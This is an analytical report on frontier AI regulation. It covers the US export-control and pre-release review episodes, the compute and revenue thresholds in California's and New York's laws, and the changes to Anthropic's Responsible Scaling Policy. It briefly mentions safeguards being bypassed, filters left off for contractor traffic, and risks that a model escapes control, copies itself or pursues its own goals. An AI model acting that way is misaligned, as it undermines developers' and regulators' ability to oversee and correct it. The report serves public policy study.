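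The legal basis is also doubtful. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether this rule covers access to a chatbot, because its future answers don't exist yet and Commerce has said that potential access is not release. Commerce could have tried to list the models as controlled items, but the category for model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the same administration had rescinded. Even that category would have covered the models only if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of any flaw in their safeguards.

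Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal tests and no agreed threshold. The public record supports the claim about tests and thresholds better than the charge of arbitrariness, since officials may have had evidence they didn't disclose. If they did, neither Anthropic's customers nor rival developers could tell what it was. The criterion in this case was an official's decision, and the new label played no part.

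### GPT-5.6 and the argument that this is licensing

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. It said it had done so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI also said that the government should not routinely control access this way over the long term. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

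Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner gave the reasoning earlier in the Center for American Progress article. On this account, the administration decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have them, and these steps together amount to licensing even though no single one does. The export controls on Anthropic make refusal risky for other developers, so a voluntary request can work like an order.

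The argument also has supporters on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order was really setting up an involuntary approval system, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved it.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that officials were now choosing who could use the newest models, but a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Section 3(c) of the order also rules out a licensing requirement based on that section. Just Security, a legal publication, says the president could not lawfully have created one, because the order invokes no statute that would support it.

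No federal rule forbids releasing an AI model without permission, so the licensing system the critics describe doesn't exist in law. Their claim is stronger in practice, because OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request and waited about two weeks before it could launch more broadly. It is a reasonable guess that OpenAI agreed out of fear of export controls, but it also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with officials.

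The missing legal basis gives a company only limited protection. Just Security expects courts to block a licensing requirement quickly, but a company has to sue first, and a developer that has just lost its main product for nineteen days may prefer to negotiate.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline but didn't publish it. Only the participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and officials went through the framework with companies at a meeting on 4 August. The order requires only the tests to be classified and has no provision on publishing the framework.

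Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Allen argues on the group's behalf that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers can use them, with no outside oversight.

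The government replied on 30 October that it was withholding everything it had found, 30 records with 60 pages in total. It did so despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's index lists the documents without revealing their contents, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it:

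- The framework is seven pages long, has the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and bears the date 31 July.
- Another seven-page document is a draft executive order of 24 May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

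The first message is from the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and more than five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were apparently clearing partners for a "covered model" before they had finished the rules for doing so, which supports Conner's account. The government also said it drew the partners from confidential customer lists companies had submitted, which suggests that companies proposed names and officials chose among them.

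The government's main ground for secrecy is that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also relies on exemptions for commercial secrets and for confidential advice within government. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents.

### Secret and public criteria

A secret test can identify dangerous models more accurately than a public compute threshold. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark able to detect dangerous ability is a better basis for oversight than Biden's order. The argument is reasonable for hacking, because a test of attacks on networks can find a small but skilled model that a compute threshold would miss. Secrecy also lets the NSA include software flaws that it could not safely publish, and it keeps the test questions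 out of developers' training data.

But outsiders can't check whether classified tests are any good. The tests may be so easy that ordinary models pass, or so artificial that a capable model fails. The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether competing models could do the same things. A published benchmark would have let independent researchers test all of the models and settle that question. With a classified one, the public would have to decide whether to believe the government or the company.

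Secrecy seems most justified as a way to stop developers from gaming the test. If a rule applies to models that solve 60 percent of a set of hacking problems, a developer can train its model to score 58 percent without making it much less dangerous, but only if it has seen the problems.

This protection is limited because the government withholds the framework from the public but not from participating companies. The order lets these companies ask about models in development and lets officials share assessments with them. A developer could submit one version, learn that it isn't covered, train it further and ask again. After a few rounds, it would know roughly where the threshold was. A developer could also avoid the tests by not volunteering its model. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information if it can lead to restrictions, so it recommends that thresholds for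 review not depend on what companies volunteer.

Secrecy harms accountability most. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so even the people building the models can't find out how the system works. Conner gives hypothetical examples of how an administration could abuse the system. It could give one political party's national committee early access as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. With a public criterion, a company could at least show that officials had treated two similar models differently.

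The government could avoid much of the conflict by publishing the standard but keeping the test questions secret, as schools do with exams. For example, the NSA could announce that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and keep the test network secret. OpenAI already publishes descriptions of the cyber abilities that lead to stronger safeguards under its policy. The Atlantic Council similarly proposes keeping some technical details classified but making public the criteria that expose a company to restrictions.

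Publishing even a general description would help developers stay just below the threshold. But the companies best placed to do that already take part in the process, and secrecy now mostly withholds the information from competitors, customers, researchers and legislators.

### Proposals for a trigger in federal law

An executive order can't bind the next president, so critics want Congress to decide when the government may restrict a model. Conner would give the president a clear but temporary power to do so, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Conner cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Conner's definition of "frontier" compares a model with the most advanced existing ones, so developers still couldn't apply it without a specified set of tests.

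The Atlantic Council wants Congress to specify which capabilities lead to review, how severe a problem must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The proposal would transfer testing to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests leading models under agreements with their developers. The Commerce Department could restrict a model only after the center issued a written finding.

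The government would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" for an emergency suspension. It would have to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

This trigger would prevent an order based only on unexplained suspicion, but it might also make officials wait too long. In the Fable 5 case, researchers had shown how to bypass the safeguards, but the government disclosed no actual attack. If "ongoing harm" means that attackers must already be using the model, officials could not act on such a discovery alone. The Atlantic Council thinks the restriction might still have happened under its rules, which implies a looser reading. Congress would have to choose between these readings. It could, for instance, allow a suspension when officials can show that serious harm is likely, as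 well as when it has begun.

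## "Frontier model" in California and New York law

California and New York law both define a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold used in Biden's revoked executive order. By August 2026, three states had laws requiring safety frameworks for frontier AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

Both states kept the 10^26 figure through two years of drafting. They mostly changed what they combined it with, such as the cost of training, the developer's revenue or the compute used for later fine-tuning.

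### SB 1047: compute and cost

State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, relied partly on a capability label. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, an early version defined "hazardous capability" as the ability to make harms such as mass-casualty weapons significantly easier to cause. Developers could avoid most duties by certifying, before training a model, that it would have no such capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", since developers can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption, as it explains in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). After that, the bill's coverage depended only on numerical thresholds.

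The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed in August, covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener defended the cost test as a way to exempt most smaller start-ups.

Over time, the cost test would have mattered more than the compute test. At the low rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run would have cost $100 million at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If prices then fell tenfold, that number would rise to 1.4 × 10^27, and a model trained with 10^27 operations would fall below the cost threshold. A state agency could have changed the compute figure starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost figure.

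Under the bill, someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible for modified copies. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behaviour. Three-tenths of GPT-4's training data would be about 4 trillion tokens, 20 million times the amount in OpenAI's guidance.

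In August Wiener added a condition that the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes this in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as protection for open-source developers. The amendments also clarified that only a person's own fine-tuning counted, because people who download an open model may not know how much fine-tuning others had done. Anthropic also won some changes that month. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credits the company with one on enforcement, but lists the $10 million condition without saying who asked for it.

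The new condition seems to have left a gap, because the drafters also added it to the definition of a "covered model derivative", the term for modified copies. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1,000 to remove its safeguards was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold and an additional test that excludes more developers from its main duties. His objection applies to that law too, but its duties are much lighter. The new law mainly requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have banned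 the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### SB 53: revenue instead of cost

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, at first used compute alone to determine which developers it covered. The early July 2025 version applied to any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Its duties would have extended to that developer's other foundation models, including smaller, efficient ones like OpenAI's o1-mini, although the developer could explain why it considered some of them safe enough to leave out.

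The same Assembly committee then added a $100 million revenue test to avoid burdening start-ups, according to its July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). By September, the threshold had risen to $500 million in revenue, and the bill no longer covered models below the compute threshold. The committee's September analysis lists both among changes made "to address opposition concerns" but does not identify who proposed either.

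Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute cumulatively, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

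This avoids the main weakness of thresholds based on pretraining alone. But the law has no equivalent of the European Commission's counting rules. A developer near the threshold has to decide for itself, for instance, whether to include the compute used to generate synthetic training data and how accurate its estimate must be.

### Most duties require both tests

A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it. A developer can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

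| Duty in California | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
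| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Most developers publish the basic facts anyway, including a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that hides a critical incident breaks the law, but the state can't fine it under that clause.

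The duties on internal use avoid some of the uncertainty of the EU's research exclusion. A large frontier developer in California must assess the risks of a frontier model that it uses only inside the company, even if it never sells the model.

Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, but it isn't the same as resources. A start-up could raise $5 billion, train a model with 10^27 operations and stay in the lighter tier because it had sold nothing. The $1 billion spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would cover it. Because affiliates' revenue also counts, a company can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales.

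### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers suits frontier AI statutes because most of the duties these statutes usually impose concern how an organisation works. A company protects its weights, investigates incidents and decides how staff may use unreleased models, and it does this for all its models together. A rule that applies to the company also doesn't need rewriting when a new training method makes a small model powerful.

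*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after the veto, advised against generic tests of developer size. It warned that such tests miss small companies with influential and possibly risky models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted this passage in a letter on SB 53, which the committee reproduces. They concluded that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size".

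SB 53 addresses the concern about companies in other industries by requiring a company to meet both the revenue and compute tests. The law doesn't apply to a supermarket chain with more than $500 million in revenue but no frontier model. The concern about small developers remains, though DeepSeek was a poor example. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had no DeepSeek model above 10^26 FLOP, so the compute test would have excluded the company whatever its revenue.

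A better example would be a company with modest sales and a model above the compute threshold. Few companies fit that description while training such a model costs tens of millions of dollars, but more will as computing gets cheaper. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". Anthropic, which supported the bill, considered the exemption appropriate because smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models.

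### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a definition closer to SB 1047's. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. The bill applied to developers that had trained at least one such model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

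It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, that buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the general threshold, so the clause would have covered some distilled models that the general threshold misses.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that it be amended. According to Gluck, the amendments brought it closer to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version replaced the cost test with California's two tiers. The amending bill became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026).

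| Text | Model test | Test for the developer | Modified or distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 and over $100 million | None | Fine-tuning of at least 3 × 10^25 and over $10 million |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | Later training by the developer counts towards the total |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Over 10^26 and over $100 million | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Distilled models over $5 million |
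| RAISE Act, amended | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | Same as SB 53 |

The distillation clause was dropped when the two states' definitions were aligned. Both final texts count the computing used for later changes to "a preceding foundation model", but they don't mention distillation, which produces a new model instead of changing the old one. A developer could therefore probably use 10^25 operations to distil a frontier model and treat the result as an ordinary model.

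The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California.

New York also adds a public register, which California lacks. Every large frontier developer must file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. The list will show which companies accept that the label applies to them.

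### A small firm that fine-tunes an open frontier model

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A firm with $3 million in revenue downloads the model, fine-tunes it on legal documents with 10^22 operations and sells access to the result. New York copied California's definitions, so the analysis is the same in both states.

The fine-tuned model is almost certainly a frontier model. The total has to include the original training run, which alone is twice the threshold.

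The firm is probably not a frontier developer. The definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the firm used one ten-thousandth of that amount. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the New York law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. That list doesn't include fine-tuning, so it doesn't settle this case.

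The definition of a frontier developer can also be read the opposite way, because it refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. If the computing power used in that run counts toward the firm's total, anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model at all becomes a frontier developer. This reading would give the words "the person has used" almost no effect, and it conflicts with the California legislature's stated aim of not "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Even if a court accepted it, the firm would have only the basic duties.

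The original developer must report critical incidents involving "its frontier models", but the texts don't specify whether a version that a stranger has fine-tuned is still one of its models. The trade groups asked California to exclude models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, but the final text has no such exclusion. If the legal model causes a disaster, the original developer could argue that the model is no longer its own, and the firm could argue that it isn't a frontier developer, so possibly neither would have to report.

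A frontier model might have no frontier developer. If one company trains an open model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another adds 6 × 10^25 more, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has exceeded it alone. SB 1047 would have had a similar gap, because its fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered. The EU's rule, by contrast, makes anyone who modifies a model responsible once they use more than a third of the original compute.

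Companies might deliberately divide training between them to stay under the compute threshold. New York's definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could add their compute together. SB 53 has no such definition. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to prevent coordinated evasion of SB 1047, and California would have to rely on similar principles for SB 53.

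### Company thresholds with legal force

Both states require each large frontier developer to decide for itself which abilities make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results.

The laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

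The developer must also "comply with" its framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Suppose a company's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. If the company releases a model without those safeguards after its own tests show the model can do this, it has broken both the law and its own policy. As under the EU's Code of Practice, a competitor whose framework sets a higher threshold could release an equally capable model without violating the law or its policy. A complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex relies on the duty to comply with the framework.

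Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable public accountability. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did. It warned that without such a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to weaken their safety programmes to compete.

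Under the law, a company can still weaken its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so the published text may be out of date for up to a month. No one has to approve the justification. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It also claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

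Enforcement also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to consider "appropriate" safeguards is harder to break than a commitment to a precise threshold. New York's law requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. Gluck thinks the different verb may make no practical difference, but the requirement for detail gives New York a somewhat stronger basis for rejecting an empty framework.

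The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer becomes "large". New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. By comparison, the EU's maximum is 3 percent of turnover. The publicity of a lawsuit may deter companies more than the fine.

### How the definition can change

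California's lawmakers gave officials less power over the definition with each bill. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds by regulation, and SB 53 originally let the attorney general redefine "large developer". Under the final version of SB 53, the Department of Technology only makes recommendations, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them.

The department must consider whether each definition still covers models and developers "at the frontier", which favours a threshold that rises as the leading models advance. But in 2024 the Assembly committee expected that models trained with 10^25 operations might one day become dangerous, which would favour a lower threshold. According to the committee's September analysis, the department may recommend replacing compute or revenue with criteria based on capability.

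The department's recommendations must also consider whether developers can tell early that a definition applies to them, whether it is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. Those factors favour compute and revenue over capability tests. The department must also align with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. But the classified tests in Trump's June 2026 order would do badly on all three factors, and an executive order may not count as a law or regulation.

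New York's new office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting requirements. Gluck contrasts this with California's reliance on recommendations. The office's rulemaking power is still narrower than the one in SB 1047, because the act doesn't expressly let the office change the 10^26 or $500 million figures. From 2028 the office must publish a yearly report with any updates it recommends.

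California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so the deadline for officials to propose a change hasn't passed in either state. SB 53 doesn't adjust its $500 million revenue figure for inflation, although SB 1047 would have adjusted its cost figures. Unless legislators amend the revenue test, it will gradually cover smaller companies in real terms.

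## Anthropic's capability thresholds and AI Safety Levels

California and New York require large developers to write, publish and follow capability thresholds. Anthropic has published its own since September 2023 in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it had revised eight times by July 2026. The company complies with the state laws through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and the RSP doesn't use the laws' definitions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" as the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, while California's definition includes much less severe harms.

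The RSP is the oldest policy of its kind, so it has the longest record of what a company does when its models approach thresholds the company set for itself.

### The 2023 policy

Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy from if-then commitments (Anthropic, 2026). If a model gained a dangerous ability, such as helping to create a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) applied to both models and safeguards, so an ASL-3 model was one dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

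Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. According to Williams and Freund, the policy allowed an exception based on others' conduct only in an "extreme emergency," when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

The testing schedule depended on effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more operations. If a company doubles its training compute and finds a method that gets twice as much out of each operation, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic had to test again after each fourfold rise, or after three months of improvements by other means, such as fine-tuning. Effective compute avoids one weakness of legal thresholds set in FLOP, which ignore better methods. But it is harder to measure, because the company has to infer it from how well a model performs. Anthropic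 still described this as an open research question in 2025.

The tests were meant to warn Anthropic early enough to react. A model that passed was expected to need at least six times its effective compute to become dangerous, and the next test was due after a fourfold increase.

In practice it couldn't establish the buffer. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it fell short during the first year:

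- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks specified in the policy without revising the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation, meaning the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability. Testers had not always let the model reason step by step, for example.
- It hadn't designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. In the next version, it extended the three-month interval to six months and replaced the buffer with informal forecasts. It argued that testing every three months had rushed its staff, and that nobody could yet predict a buffer with confidence. Those explanations are reasonable, but this was also the first time Anthropic missed its own requirements and then relaxed them.

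### Version 2.0: ASL stops naming models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, stopped using "ASL" for both a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards it needed. It used "Capability Threshold" for the abilities and kept "ASL" for the safeguards. A model that would earlier have been called an ASL-3 model was now described as needing the ASL-3 Standard.

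The separation let Anthropic match safeguards to particular abilities. In a later version of its policy, a model that could do an entry-level AI researcher's job needed ASL-3 security against theft, but not the ASL-3 measures against misuse by customers.

Anthropic also downgraded the threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep running without human help. The 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for models with this ability. In 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which a model reached when it could complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint led to more testing and preparation, but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had not understood the threat well when it set the original threshold, and that it no longer thought these abilities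 required ASL-3. It also added a new threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

The largest change was in the evidence required. In 2023 the board approved particular tests in advance. From 2024 Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. To do so, it had to identify the likely threats, report strong negative test results, show that skilled testers couldn't draw out the ability even with the model's safety training removed, and forecast how much the model might improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic couldn't make the case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

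This trigger is strict, but it also gave the company more discretion. The chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether an affirmative case was good enough, whereas an outsider can check whether a model failed a test that the company named in advance.

### ASL-3 in May 2025

Biological weapons were the first area in which Anthropic failed to make an affirmative case. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets a threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic compared what attackers with funding and up to a year could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023.

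In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections, starting with Claude Opus 4, without establishing that the model had crossed the capability threshold. It later described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

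The trigger worked as Anthropic had written it, since doubt alone led to stronger safeguards. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for action.

For deployment, ASL-3 required layers of defence strong enough that attackers would be very unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers, programs that scan users' messages and the model's answers. For security, ASL-3 required Anthropic to protect the model's weights against most attackers, including criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not against governments that specifically targeted the company.

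Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard on 14 May, when all of Anthropic's models were still under ASL-2. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request it, and these employees are the best placed to steal a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out a theft, and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get around the safeguards than to obtain stolen weights. That may be correct, but the change made the standard easier to meet shortly before Anthropic had to comply with it.

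Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment safeguards had a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers didn't run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. For those eleven months, the ASL-3 label described safeguards that Anthropic intended to have but had not fully put in place. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

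### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security and an affirmative case explaining how the company had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own.

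On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

METR (2026), the evaluation organisation, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the autonomy tests, scoring too close to the top for them to measure anything further. In its updated review, METR found that the decision therefore rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

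Those employees know the job better than any outside tester. But 16 is a small sample, and they were judging their employer's product on a question with consequences for the company.

Anthropic treated doubt differently in the two cases. In May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help with weapons, it acted as though the model had crossed the threshold. In February 2026, it decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, although it found this hard to rule out. This made only a modest practical difference, because ASL-3 security was already in place and Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 that covered much of the same ground as the affirmative case would have. It had promised such reports for new models when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to rely on the subjective assessments alone.

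### Version 3.0: company plans and industry recommendations

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The table compares the requirements before and after the change.

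| Ability | Version 2.2: required of Anthropic | Version 3: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3: recommended to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices with known types of weapon | ASL-3 deployment and security standards | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
| Helping expert teams with new weapons | ASL-4 standards expected, details to follow | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over more uses | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
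| Greatly accelerating AI research | At least ASL-4 security, probably with an affirmative case | Security research, complete logs of AI development, alignment tests, Risk Reports with outside review | The same argument even for attackers backed by leading states, and for company insiders and the AI models themselves |

RAND, a research institute, grades the security of model weights from 1 to 5. Level 4 should stop theft by state-level attackers. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set roughly that goal for its most advanced capability thresholds. It now recommends that goal for all AI developers but commits to less itself.

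Version 3.0 also removed the implied commitment to pause. Under version 2.2, if interim measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw a model from use or delete its weights, and it would pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI has a similar clause.

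Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. Neither promise applies if one rival is close behind and careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it worries about. Version 3.1 added that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances.

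Anthropic lists its near-term plans in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", whose goals are public but not binding. The roadmap includes projects to explore unusual ways to achieve very strong security. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of these projects from 15 May to 30 September to spend the resources on more general security improvements, which may have been a better use of them (Anthropic, 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic publicly explains a missed goal, whereas under the old policy it was supposed to restrict a model if safeguards were missing.

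Anthropic also changed its testing schedule and now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must separately analyse a publicly released model only if it decides that the model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy no longer defines that threshold with a figure, such as a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on this kind of comparison between models, starting from the finding that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

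Anthropic has changed the meaning of ASL twice. In 2023 the term referred to both models and safeguards, and in 2024 it referred to present and future safeguards. Since February 2026 Anthropic has used it only for the protections it maintains on existing models. It considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, so ASL-4 no longer exists as a future level.

### The AI research threshold

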